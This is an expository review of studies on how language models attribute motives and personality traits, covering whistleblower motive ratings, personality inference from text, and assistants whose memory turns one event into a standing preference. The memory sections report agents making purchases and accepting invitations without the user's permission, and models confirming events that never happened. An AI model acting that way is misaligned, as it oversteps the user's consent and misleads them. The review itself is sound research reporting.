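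In the closest published study, *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o itself wrote an essay for or against the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and the researchers measured its stated opinion of him. That opinion moved towards the position taken in the essay, and it moved much further when the prompt implied that GPT-4o could choose which essay to write. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), choice affected GPT-4o far more than it affects people.

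This shows that mentioning a choice can strongly affect what a model says about itself. It does not show how a model would judge another writer, but it suggests another reason why an assigned essay can be informative. If writing an essay changes the writer's mind, the essay is evidence of what the writer thinks afterwards, even if nobody would have refused to write it.

The test would cost little to run, but it would probably have some of the problems that Park and colleagues met. In six of their 14 studies, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer in all or nearly all of about 1,000 runs, so the researchers could not analyse the results as planned. In one study, GPT-3.5 called itself a conservative in 99.6% of runs, but a liberal in 99.3% when the order of the options was reversed. A tester should therefore ask for a probability instead of a choice between labels, and reverse the scale in half of the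 runs.

The Castro experiment is a bad choice of material because it is in so many psychology textbooks. A model that recognises it may give the textbook answer, which is that an assigned essay reveals nothing about its writer. That answer is slightly wrong if some people would refuse the assignment, as Walker and colleagues argued. An essay on a new local controversy would avoid the recognition problem.

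The tester can also check whether a model's answer follows from its own estimates. In separate conversations, the tester asks what share of students support the policy, and what share of its opponents would write in favour of it if an instructor told them to. Suppose the model's estimates are 40% and 80%, and assume every supporter would comply. An assigned essay in favour should then raise the probability that its writer supports the policy from 0.40 to 0.45. If the model answers 0.65, it overattributes by its own estimates. An answer of 0.40 is too low because some opponents would have refused.

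## Motives attributed to a whistleblowing physician

Observers can also read too much into a freely chosen act. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) examined what five models infer from one such decision by a possible whistleblower, someone who could report wrongdoing in their own organisation. They compared the models' ratings with those of 867 people.

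Each reader imagines working at a hospital where a colleague, Dr Schmitt, has billed a health insurer for more services than patients received. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer either tells nobody or informs the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. The story mentions no pressure on Dr Bauer to speak up or stay silent, and gives no reason for the decision.

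Readers rated twelve statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), three for each motive.

| Motive | Example: "Dr Bauer wanted to..." |
|---|---|
| Duty | do the right thing |
| Helping others | support others |
| Self-interest | gain an advantage for themselves |
| Hostility | humiliate others |

They also rated Dr Bauer on sixteen traits, such as honest, loyal, kind and courageous, and the character score is the average of these ratings. The traits are dispositions, unlike the motives, which were rated for a single act.

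The human ratings came from an earlier German study with two groups, of 125 and 742 people. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-120b. For each group, every model responded to each version of the story 200 times, answering as Germans whose ages, genders and student status resembled those of the group.

### How reporting the fraud changed the ratings

The table compares a Dr Bauer who reported the fraud, by any route, with one who stayed silent. The human figures are for the group of 125.

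| Rater | Helping others | Hostility | Duty | Self-interest | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.01 | +0.66 | +2.55 | −0.80 | +1.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.65 | +0.26 | +0.62 | −0.31 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.74 | −0.20 | +1.74 | −1.06 | +1.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.15 | +0.49 | +4.95 | −2.76 | +2.21 |
| GPT-4o | +2.60 | −0.15 | +3.62 | −0.73 | +2.27 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.52 | −0.38 | +3.93 | −3.07 | +2.61 |

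People rated the wish to help no higher in a physician who reported than in one who stayed silent, but every model rated it higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated hostility higher in the physician who reported. Two models did too, but by a smaller margin, and the other three rated it slightly lower.

People's ratings depended a lot on whom the physician told, which the averages don't show. They rated hostility at 2.06 for silence, 1.98 for telling the hospital, 2.50 for telling the authorities and 3.68 for telling the newspaper, so most of the increase came from the newspaper. Compared with silence, Gemini and Llama also rated hostility about 1.1 points higher for the newspaper, but GPT-4o rated it only 0.15 higher, and the other two models rated it slightly lower. People's ratings of the wish to help rose a little for the hospital and the authorities and fell by 0.44 for the newspaper,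 so their average barely changed.

People may also have credited the silent physician with wanting to help because silence protects Dr Schmitt, who could be one of the unspecified "others" in the statements. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used a similar story about an insurance employee, whose behaviour people had explained in their own words. When the employee kept quiet, 53% of people's answers mentioned a wish to help someone, compared with 13% of the answers from Google's Gemma 4 12B. The models' large increases may therefore come partly from overlooking a kind motive for silence, not just from taking a kind view of reporting.

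### The same ranking with different motives

People gave the highest character scores for telling the hospital, followed by the authorities, the newspaper and silence. The models ranked the four options similarly, and their average scores correlated between 0.90 and 0.95 with those of the smaller human group. But a correlation across only four averages can miss large disagreements. Llama's correlation was 0.92, even though it scored silence (4.09) and the newspaper (4.08) almost equally and the smaller human group scored the newspaper 0.68 points higher. GPT-4o scored the newspaper 2.04 points above silence, compared with 0.19 in the larger human group.

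Hostility ratings were also more weakly related to character ratings in the models than in people. Among people who read the same version and gave the same ratings for the other motives, each extra point of hostility went with a character score about 0.14 points lower. In most of the models, the change was between −0.07 and +0.01. The difference from people was statistically significant for four of the five models. Readers gave all their ratings together, so this doesn't show that anyone worked out the motive first and then judged the character.

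A physician's motive, like a voter's reasons, affects what an observer should expect next. A physician who acts from duty will probably report another fraud, whoever commits it, but one who mainly wanted to humiliate Dr Schmitt might ignore the same fraud if a friend committed it. Anyone comparing only the character rankings would have concluded that the models judged Dr Bauer much as people do.

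### Kinder to those who report, but not to everyone

On average, the models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and hostility 1.07 points lower. However, GPT-4o (2.53), gpt-oss-120b (2.19) and Gemini (1.95) gave the silent physician lower character scores than people did (2.70). All three gave higher scores than people did to a physician who reported. A general tendency to think well of people may therefore not fully explain the models' ratings.

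For these three models, the decision to report changed the character score about twice as much as it did for people. This is the study's best evidence that models infer more about lasting character from one act. The other two models gave higher scores than people did to both the physician who reported and the one who stayed silent, and the decision changed their scores less. So the models did not all draw a stronger inference about character, though all five inferred a stronger wish to help.

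These five models are well behind the best models of late 2026, but Wu and Shi found similar motive ratings in Gemma 4 12B and four current Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When the physician reported the fraud, the Claude models rated the wish to help 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, and hostility 0.08 to 1.71 points lower. When the physician stayed silent, Gemma rated all four motives, good and bad, lower than people did.

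Models can also rate harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested three small models for this pattern, which is known in people as the Knobe effect, using 80 stories. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates how intentionally Bill caused the deaths on a scale from 0 to 10. All three models showed the effect after training to follow instructions, while the versions from before that training showed much less of it.

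Both results would make sense if models tend to infer good motives from good acts and bad motives from bad ones, although causing harm intentionally is different from acting out of hostility, and Bill's conduct is far worse than anything Dr Bauer does. Testing this explanation would require giving the same models a range of acts, from admirable to cruel, that leave the motive equally unclear.

### When models mention malice

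To test whether Gemma would mention hostility without being asked to rate it, Wu and Shi had it complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" for the insurance story. People had named a hostile motive, such as revenge or embarrassing colleagues, in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on what Stephan did. Gemma did so in at most 1% of its completions. However, it had less room than people to mention a second motive, because Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each completion.

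Gemma named hostile motives in 55% to 93% of completions when the story included an added sentence saying that Stephan had a grudge against the colleagues, but in no more than 7% when the added sentence was an equally long one about Stephan moving an armchair. A grudge is evidence of hostility, so some increase is correct. But nobody showed the grudge version to people for comparison, so Gemma's increase could be about right or far too large.

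Wu and Shi also investigated whether Gemma gives low hostility ratings because training has taught it not to voice suspicions. They trained simple classifiers to recognise each motive from Gemma's internal activity as it processed short texts that stated the motive outright. They then applied the classifiers to Gemma's activity just before it rated Dr Bauer. The table gives the results for telling the hospital. Both measures are scaled so that texts stating the motive score 1 and texts stating an opposing motive score 0.

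| Motive | Internal reading | Gemma's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Hostility | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Gemma's ratings of self-interest and hostility match its internal readings within the margin of error, so there is no sign of suspicion that the ratings leave out. Its ratings of duty and helping others are well above the internal readings. Wu and Shi conclude that correcting a model's answers could reduce the excess of good motives but could not add suspicions that were missing internally. When they shifted Gemma's internal activity enough to raise its hostility ratings to the human level, its ratings of the wish to help rose even further above people's.

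The classifiers can detect only one kind of pattern, so a low reading does not prove that Gemma has no other information about the motive. Gemma is also a fairly small model, and nobody outside Anthropic can run this test on the Claude models because their internal activity is not public.

### Top ratings and second-hand stories

In Wu and Dreher's study, 45% to 71% of responses, depending on the model, gave all three statements about duty a 6, the highest rating. Gemini did so every time Dr Bauer told the hospital or the authorities. Ratings at the top of the scale can't show whether a model attributes one act more strongly to duty than another. They also vary less, which makes the weak link between hostility and character in the models' responses harder to interpret.

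The models also responded weakly to how the reader had learned of the events. The 125 people read that the events had recently happened in their own team, while the 742 read that they had heard about them by chance some time later. Hearsay is less reliable, which is a reason to infer less from it. The 742 rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower than the 125 did, while the five models' ratings of duty changed by between −0.06 and +0.07.

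This comparison is weak evidence that people allow for hearsay, because the second group was also about 16 years older on average and the researchers had recruited it differently. In *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 48 Chinese students to read 24 everyday stories about help, such as sharing an umbrella, as either the helper or the recipient. Students who read as the recipient rated the recipient's gratitude 0.76 points higher on a five-point scale than those who read as the helper. In twelve recent models, the difference ranged from 0.05 to 0.73 points, and in eleven it was clearly smaller than in people. The models did respond to the facts of the stories, and eleven of the twelve responded more strongly than people did to how badly someone needed the help.

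### Whether the models' reading is wrong

Dr Bauer is fictional and has no true motive, so human ratings serve only as a point of comparison, and people may well be too suspicious of whistleblowers. The ratings also can't be read as probabilities, because a 5 for "wanted to help others" could mean either that Dr Bauer probably wanted to help or that Dr Bauer certainly wanted to, and quite strongly. One act can also have several motives, so a high rating for duty doesn't require a low one for hostility.

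The right size of the change depends on how often physicians with different motives report such a fraud, which nobody has measured. Suppose half of the physicians who discover one care strongly about helping others, and that 60% of them report it, compared with 30% of the rest. Then 67% of those who report care strongly about helping, compared with 36% of those who stay silent, so an observer should infer a much stronger wish to help in a physician who reports. But if many caring physicians stay silent to protect their colleague, so that both groups report equally often, reporting is no evidence of a wish to help. The models have the direction right in the first case, and people do in the second.

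A rating scale also has no option for answering that the motive is unclear, though people often ask models about unclear motives. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) put 24 questions about ambiguous behaviour to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. One was about a date who laughed all evening but left without mentioning another meeting. Gemini answered that there was "a strong possibility she's interested in seeing you again." In another, a student worried about a teacher's low opinion, and Claude answered that they were probably reading too much into it. By the study's count, only 9 of the 72 answers left the meaning open.

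Both of those answers are kind to the other person, but Yuan and colleagues did not code for kindness, so the study doesn't show whether kind readings were typical. A single author did the coding and used a strict criterion. An answer failed if its advice presupposed a particular reading, and 63 of the 72 failed on that ground. One of them was about a friend who hadn't repaid a loan and might have forgotten or be avoiding the subject. Gemini favoured one explanation and recommended a gentle conversation, which is also sensible advice for someone who doesn't know the friend's motive.

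## Inferring personality from conversations

Unlike Dr Bauer, the people in tests of personality inference are real, and they have filled in questionnaires about themselves. A model estimates a person's traits from something the person wrote or said, and researchers compare the estimates with the person's questionnaire answers.

Most of these tests use the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organisation and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (empathy and cooperation) and neuroticism (anxiety and unstable moods). In the BFI-10, a common short questionnaire, people rate two statements for each trait from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). For conscientiousness, these are "tends to be lazy" and "does a thorough job". Two statements measure a trait only roughly, and people don't always know or admit what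 they are like. A trait is a disposition but not a value, since a conscientious person may work hard for almost any cause.

### Interviews with 518 people

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews with US adults from studies of how people adjust to difficult events, such as illness or stress at work. Interviewers asked about the person's day, a recent difficulty, how they coped with it, another unpleasant event and a pleasant one. The transcripts averaged nearly 3,000 words. Of the 555 people interviewed, 518 had complete BFI-10 scores from the same session.

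GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 each played a clinical psychologist and predicted each person's ten ratings. The prompt told them to score only what the person had expressed and to use 3 for "neutral or unclear". For some of the statements, the table gives the best correlation any of the three models achieved.

| Statement | Best correlation with people's own ratings |
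|---|---|
| Tends to be lazy | 0.27 |
| Tends to find fault with others | 0.17 |
| Has an active imagination | 0.15 |
| Is reserved | 0.05 |
| Gets nervous easily | 0.04 |
| Is outgoing, sociable | −0.02 |

Even the highest of these correlations, 0.27, accounts for only about 7% of the variation in people's answers. When the models scored the five traits directly, the highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait.

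Zhu and colleagues also sorted the trait scores into low, moderate and high. The model's category matched the person's own between 14% and 42% of the time, depending on the model and trait. Most estimates were within one category of the correct one, but a model that rated everyone moderate would always achieve that. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, never rose above 0.06.

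The models put too many people in the high category for agreeableness and conscientiousness, by nearly 300 in the worst cases, partly because a predicted score counted as high at 3.5 while a person's own score had to reach 4. On single statements, the models often underestimated agreement. About 400 people agreed that they had an active imagination, but GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama each predicted agreement for fewer than 100. People asked about their hardships have little occasion to show imagination, and the models may have treated its absence from the transcript as evidence against it, despite the instruction to use 3 when the evidence was unclear.

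The printed prompts contain the person's answers but not the interviewer's questions. A model that doesn't know the interviewer asked for an unpleasant event could mistake the answer for a sign of a gloomy character. Running the same transcripts with and without the questions would test for correspondence bias directly, but the study did not include this comparison. It compared prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning and found little difference, but this result is hard to interpret because the two prompts are nearly identical as printed and both ask for reasoning in steps.

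An earlier study by the same team, *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini interviews with 102 people, 94% of them men. Here the prompt included the questions. The highest trait correlation was still only about 0.2, roughly the smallest that would be unlikely to occur by chance in a sample of that size. GPT-4o's average estimate of neuroticism was off by nearly one point on the five-point scale. The researchers had also removed common English words from the transcripts, a category that usually includes "not", and this may have hidden some of the evidence.

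Models have done better with other material. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) had commercial models score spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with people's questionnaires about as well as, or better than, ratings by people who know them usually do. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 600 people who talked to a chatbot. GPT-4's estimates correlated about 0.44 with the questionnaire when the chatbot's task was to assess the user's personality. The correlations were lowest when it acted as a neutral assistant, which is how most people use a chatbot.

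### How much text a judge needs

A judge who has read only a few sentences should give nearly everyone an estimate close to the average, and move further from it as evidence accumulates. How far depends on the correlation between the judge's estimates and the real scores. If the correlation is 0.2, the best estimates vary only 0.2 times as much as the real scores do.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of length by giving one of OpenAI's small models the first 100 words of each interview, the first 1,000 words, or all of it. With 100 words, most correlations were below 0.06, and the one for extraversion was negative. With correlations that low, a careful judge would have given everyone nearly the same score. With 1,000 words, the correlations reached about 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and they were no higher with the full transcripts.

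The model's estimates varied more when it read more, as they should. But its typical error also grew, reaching 1.63 points for agreeableness with the full transcript. A judge who makes the best use of the evidence never gets worse with more of it. If the correlation rises from 0.06 to 0.22, such a judge's typical error should fall by about 2%.

The model therefore got a little real information from the longer text, but it changed its estimates too much, in the wrong direction on average, or both. If the estimates vary too much between people, that would mean the model inferred too much from the text, whereas an average that is too high for the whole group would suggest a wrong prior. The published figures don't distinguish between these two errors.

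### Low accuracy and overconfidence

A correlation of 0.1 does not by itself show overattribution. A judge makes no unjustified inference by saying they can't tell people apart and giving everyone the average score. None of the interview results above include a confidence rating.

In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) gave GPT-4o 2,347 student essays and the tweets of 294 people, and asked it to score each trait from −0.5 to 0.5 and rate its confidence from 0 to 1. Their figures also make it possible to calculate whether the scores were too extreme. Multiplying the correlation by the spread of people's own scores, and dividing by the spread of GPT-4o's, gives the average real difference between two people whom GPT-4o rates one point apart. That difference would be one point if GPT-4o's scores were well calibrated, and less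 if they were too extreme.

| Trait | Essays: real difference per point | Essays: confidence | Tweets: real difference per point | Tweets: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Neuroticism | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Agreeableness | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.71 | −0.04 | 0.79 |

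GPT-4o exaggerated the differences between people on every trait, usually by a factor of three or more. Random errors in the questionnaire can't explain this, because they lower the correlation and widen the spread of people's scores, and these two effects cancel out in this calculation. Guessing the group's average score for everyone would have given a smaller typical error than GPT-4o's on all five traits, for both essays and tweets, although GPT-4o did not have those averages.

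The prompt defined a score of −0.5 as "if a trait does not apply" and 0.5 as if it does, so GPT-4o may have been rating how strongly the text displayed a trait rather than predicting a questionnaire score. An assistant that used these ratings as predictions would still overattribute traits.

The confidence ratings were little help in identifying bad estimates. For tweets, GPT-4o was most confident about extraversion and openness, where its scores were nearly useless. When Piastra and Catellani gave it fewer tweets, the correlations fell towards zero but its confidence dropped only somewhat. GPT-4o also tended to avoid scores near the middle of the scale, where an unsure judge would put most people. The confidence scale had no exact meaning, so a rating of 0.8 can't be right or wrong the way a probability can, but ratings should at least be lower for worse estimates.

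This matters for systems that use such ratings to decide how much to learn from a message. In *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a model estimates a user's traits during conversation and gives a confidence for each, but can leave a trait blank. The system treats each estimate as a noisy measurement whose variance is 1 minus the confidence. Suppose it starts with an extraversion of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.04, and one message suggests 0.9. The new estimate is 0.53 if the model's confidence is 0.5, and 0.61 if it is 0.9. At a confidence of 1 it is 0.89, because the formula then gives a single message far more weight than everything before it.

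Ten messages that each suggest 0.9 with a confidence of 0.9 would raise the estimate to 0.82, even if all ten came from the same party. Lin and colleagues add a separate method, adjusted on examples with known answers, that turns an estimate into a set of plausible values. The sets contained the true value 92% to 98% of the time, against a target of 90%. This protects against false certainty only if whatever uses the profile considers the whole set, not just the best guess.

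### Traits inferred from preferences

Users' preferences also reveal their personalities. In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1,200 invented preferences, each written to express a high or low level of one Big Five trait. In one example, a person enjoys live music only from a standing area close to the stage. The model that labelled this preference rated the person 7 out of 7 for extraversion (confidence 0.9) and 1 out of 7 for neuroticism (confidence 0.8). It gave a neutral 4 for both conscientiousness and agreeableness (confidence 0.1).

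The last two answers are what a careful judge would give without evidence. The first is hard to justify. If a 7 means the most extraverted tenth of people and the 0.9 is a probability, then those people would have to be 81 times as likely as everyone else to have this preference, yet many quiet people also want to see the band. The label suits the researchers' purpose because they wanted a statement that expressed extraversion, but a real user who said the same thing might not be extraverted.

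Zhao and colleagues then asked a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to name the trait level behind 200 preferences, half reflecting a high level and half a low one. It was right 54.5% of the time, when always answering "high" would have scored 50%. It identified every high level correctly, but no more than 40% of the low levels for any trait. A general bias towards finding the trait present fits these results better than the researchers' explanation, which is that training makes models avoid saying unflattering things about users. Low neuroticism is flattering, yet Gemma missed it 60% of the time. Di Cursi and colleagues found a similar bias in five models that had to say whether a text expressed a trait, and it grew stronger when the prompt described the trait in more detail.

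The main PACIFIC test doesn't ask for traits. A model sees some of a user's preferences and picks which of four answers to a new question would suit that user, though none of the preferences concerns the question's topic. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Preferences supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| 5, expressing various traits | 61.5% |
| 25, expressing various traits | 59.5% |
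| 5, all expressing the trait that decides the answer | 99.25% |

Accuracy fell by two points, or 8 questions out of 400, when the number of mixed preferences rose from 5 to 25. A drop that small could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the extra preferences didn't help. They might have helped with a real user, because one person's preferences should form a consistent picture as they accumulate. The preferences in the mixed sets were written separately to express different traits, so they don't necessarily fit together. Gemini also wasn't asked how sure it was, so the test doesn't show whether extra preferences made it more confident without making it more accurate.

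### How one cue could affect a whole profile

People have firm ideas about which traits go together. For example, they assume that a friendly person is probably also forgiving. Psychologists call these ideas an implicit personality theory. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) found a similar structure inside the language model Qwen 2.5 7B.

The researchers used 77 million ratings of fictional characters to calculate how strongly each pair of traits goes together across characters. They then had Qwen act out opposite ends of each trait, for example as a brave character and a cowardly one facing the same situation, recorded the difference in its internal activity, and compared these differences for 385 traits. Pairs of traits that people see as related were usually related inside Qwen too. The correlation between the two sets of relationships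 was 0.77, and 0.71 when near-synonyms were excluded. The two main dimensions in Qwen resembled warmth and competence, which psychologists had already found in people's impressions of each other.

If a model uses this structure when it judges someone, evidence of one trait may raise its estimates of others. Some of that would be correct. If two traits correlate at 0.3 in the population, evidence that moves the estimate of one by a standard deviation should move the estimate of the other by 0.3 standard deviations. The model overattributes if it assumes a stronger correlation than exists, or if its first estimate was too extreme. An assistant could then record a user as outgoing, adventurous and calm because of one remark about concerts, and later treat these as three separate findings. This is a hypothesis that no one has shown to be true. Geng and colleagues studied a single model and did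 not test whether it uses the structure when it judges people.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support in *From Five Dimensions to Many*. They gave models 816 people's answers to 20 Big Five questions and had the models predict the same people's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress and resilience. Every model exaggerated the correlations between characteristics. Gemini 2.5 Flash exaggerated them by a factor of 1.42, so a real correlation of 0.30 became about 0.43.

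Liu and colleagues suggest that the models filter out the random errors that weaken correlations between real questionnaires, and they note that the models that exaggerated more also predicted people better. An even simpler explanation is that the models predict different traits from the same information. If stress and anxiety each correlate 0.5 with neuroticism and have nothing else in common, their real correlation is 0.25. But a judge who knows only people's neuroticism has to predict both from the same number, so the two predictions correlate perfectly. Even an ideal judge would show this kind of exaggeration, so it doesn't prove that a model overestimates how strongly the traits are linked.

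A direct test would add one sentence, such as "I love big parties", to a neutral text and measure how much the model's estimates of all five traits change. The tester could then compare these changes with the differences in questionnaire scores between people who love big parties and people who don't. To find out whether the model's internal structure is responsible, the tester could strengthen the activity that represents sociability in an open model and check whether its estimates of unrelated traits also rise.

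## When an assistant's memory turns one event into a standing preference

An assistant that guesses someone's personality from one conversation does little harm if it forgets the guess when the chat ends. If it has a memory, it can store the guess as a fact and act on it months later, when it no longer has the conversation that would show how weak the evidence was.

### How a gift becomes a taste

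OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both have memory features, as Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) note in *Know It, Act on It*, and developers can add memory to other assistants with open-source systems such as Mem0. In a typical system, a language model reads a conversation and extracts the statements that seem worth keeping. The system stores them, sometimes merging them with similar entries or overwriting old ones. When the user makes a new request, the system retrieves the few entries closest to it in meaning, and the assistant reads them along with the request before acting.

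Suppose a user asks an assistant to order a bottle of smoky whisky for a friend's birthday. The model that extracts memories writes "likes smoky whisky", and the system stores it. A month later, the user asks for something to drink after dinner. The system retrieves the entry because it concerns drinks, and the assistant orders a whisky that the user may not like.

The assistant can lose or ignore the fact that the bottle was a gift. The model may not record it, or may put it in a separate entry about the friend's birthday, which the system won't retrieve for a question about drinks. The assistant may also read that the whisky was a gift and order it anyway.

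A purchase is much weaker evidence of a user's own taste if it was a gift, so a memory that omits this fact can mislead the assistant. Suppose 20% of users like smoky whisky. When buying a bottle for themselves, 50% of those users choose smoky whisky, compared with 5% of other users, so the purchase raises the probability that the buyer likes it from 0.20 to 0.71. When buying for a friend, perhaps 15% and 10% choose it, because they are thinking of the friend's taste, and the probability rises only to 0.27. If the assistant mistakes the gift for a preference and orders another bottle, that order enters the user's purchase history and can reinforce the mistake.

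*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026) tested a similar case with ten pairs of invented conversations. In one pair, a user says they have got into jasmine tea and later mentions buying more, for themselves in one conversation and as a birthday gift for their sister in the other. The user then wants a suggestion of something to buy for themselves. In the gift versions, the researchers expected the assistant to suggest something new. One model did so in none of the ten gift cases, and another did so in one.

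Suggesting the tea again was reasonable, even though the scores look very poor, because the user had already said they liked it. All ten memories also recorded that the purchase was a gift, and Lu and colleagues accept that the result does not show a failure to attribute the gift correctly. A better test would leave out the user's remark about liking the tea.

### A suggestion stored as the user's preference

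*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a clearer error, in which the user had expressed no preference. An assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The user ignored this and asked, "When does my passport expire?" A memory system called LangMem still stored that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and gave as an example a memoir that the user had supposedly chosen. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four models tested bought the version read by the author without checking. One model's output gave the reason as "per your preference for author narration over celebrity reads."

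The full study has 160 scenarios, each beginning with a suggestion from the assistant. In one, the assistant offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version the user agrees, and in the other the user ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. At least two weeks later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The assistant should accept if the user agreed to the offer and ask first if the user ignored it. It scores a point only if it gets both versions right, so an assistant that always acts or always asks earns nothing.

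Four small, fast models, each tested with four memory systems, got 0% to 23% of the pairs right. They did no better when given the complete conversations instead, scoring 3% to 14%. Models can score low by being too cautious or not cautious enough. With a memory system, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite acted on 72% to 84% of ignored suggestions, while Qwen3.8-Flash acted on 26% to 36%. Many of Qwen's failures were therefore probably cases where it asked for permission it already had.

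Chen and colleagues also compared these conversations with ones in which the assistant never made the suggestion. Models took the suggested action 9 to 44 percentage points more often when the user had ignored the suggestion. Some increase in the estimated preference could be justified, because people who are happy with a suggestion sometimes move on without saying so. In a large collection of real chats, users accepted 41% of assistants' proposals only implicitly and did not respond to another 24%. But even if a user probably likes authors' readings, the assistant still doesn't have permission to make a purchase.

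The researchers traced where each system lost the information about whether the user had agreed:

| Memory | Lost when writing | Lost when retrieving | Available but not used | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete conversations | 0% | 0% | 71% | 29% |
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% | 17% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% | 17% |
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% | 23% |

A-Mem's retrieval failures happen because a reply such as "Perfect, make that the default going forward" doesn't mention invitations, so a search for entries about invitations doesn't find it.

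Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, made the same kind of mistake as LangMem. When they stored an ignored suggestion, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

Models did much better when told which suggestions the user had accepted. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek scored 7% when it saw only the suggestions, 16% when it saw the complete conversations, and 73% when each suggestion came with a label for whether the user had agreed. So the model could use information about the user's agreement when it was explicit, but rarely worked it out from the dialogue.

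Chen and colleagues based a remedy on this, called the Grounding Layer. It records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, citing the dialogue as evidence. It checks this record before any consequential action. When DeepSeek had the complete conversations, the layer raised its score from 6% to 56%. With LangMem, it acted without permission in 9% of cases, down from 30%.

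### A true preference in the wrong situation

The audiobook entry was false, but an assistant can also store a true preference and apply it where it doesn't belong. Deleting that preference would be the wrong fix, because it will be useful another day. Only the false entry can be a case of correspondence bias. Misapplying a true preference is closer to the broader fundamental attribution error, because the assistant gives the situation too little weight.

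Two benchmarks published in January 2026 mostly measure misapplied preferences. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. A memory system may retrieve the preference because it and the request both concern audio, and the assistant may then recommend fast tracks. The paper's benchmark, RPEval, pairs a preference with a request and has a model decide whether the answer should ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or be based mainly on it. The table shows how often people and models chose correctly.

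| Right label | People | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 86% | 6% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| Support | 100% | 84% | 78% | 34% | 58% |
| Dominate | 98% | 24% | 82% | 96% | 82% |

The models did badly at ignoring irrelevant preferences, even though the prompt included a reminder to judge whether each one applied. GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.1, which fits Feng and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are worse at this, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest model, scored lowest of all.

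*OP-Bench* defines the problem more broadly. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) count three behaviours as over-personalisation: bringing up irrelevant personal details, giving nearly the same personalised answer to different questions, and agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. They tested six models on 1,700 questions about 20 users and found that adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%.

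For questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 out of 100 without memory, 78 with a simple search of past conversations, and 38 with a more elaborate system called MemU. Part of the drop was inevitable, because an assistant without memory can't bring up irrelevant personal details, so comparing memory systems with each other is more informative than comparing them with no memory. Hu and colleagues found that systems that summarise the user or profile their personality tended to do worse than simple search. They also found that memory systems retrieved entries even when none was relevant, and that models attended more than twice as much to the retrieved text as to the question, after adjusting for length.

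Only one part of OP-Bench directly tests false beliefs about the user. In 200 questions, the user refers to a plausible event that never happened, and the assistant should not confirm it. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 on these questions without memory and between 22 and 27 with it. Access to stored memories apparently made the model more likely to confirm events that never happened.

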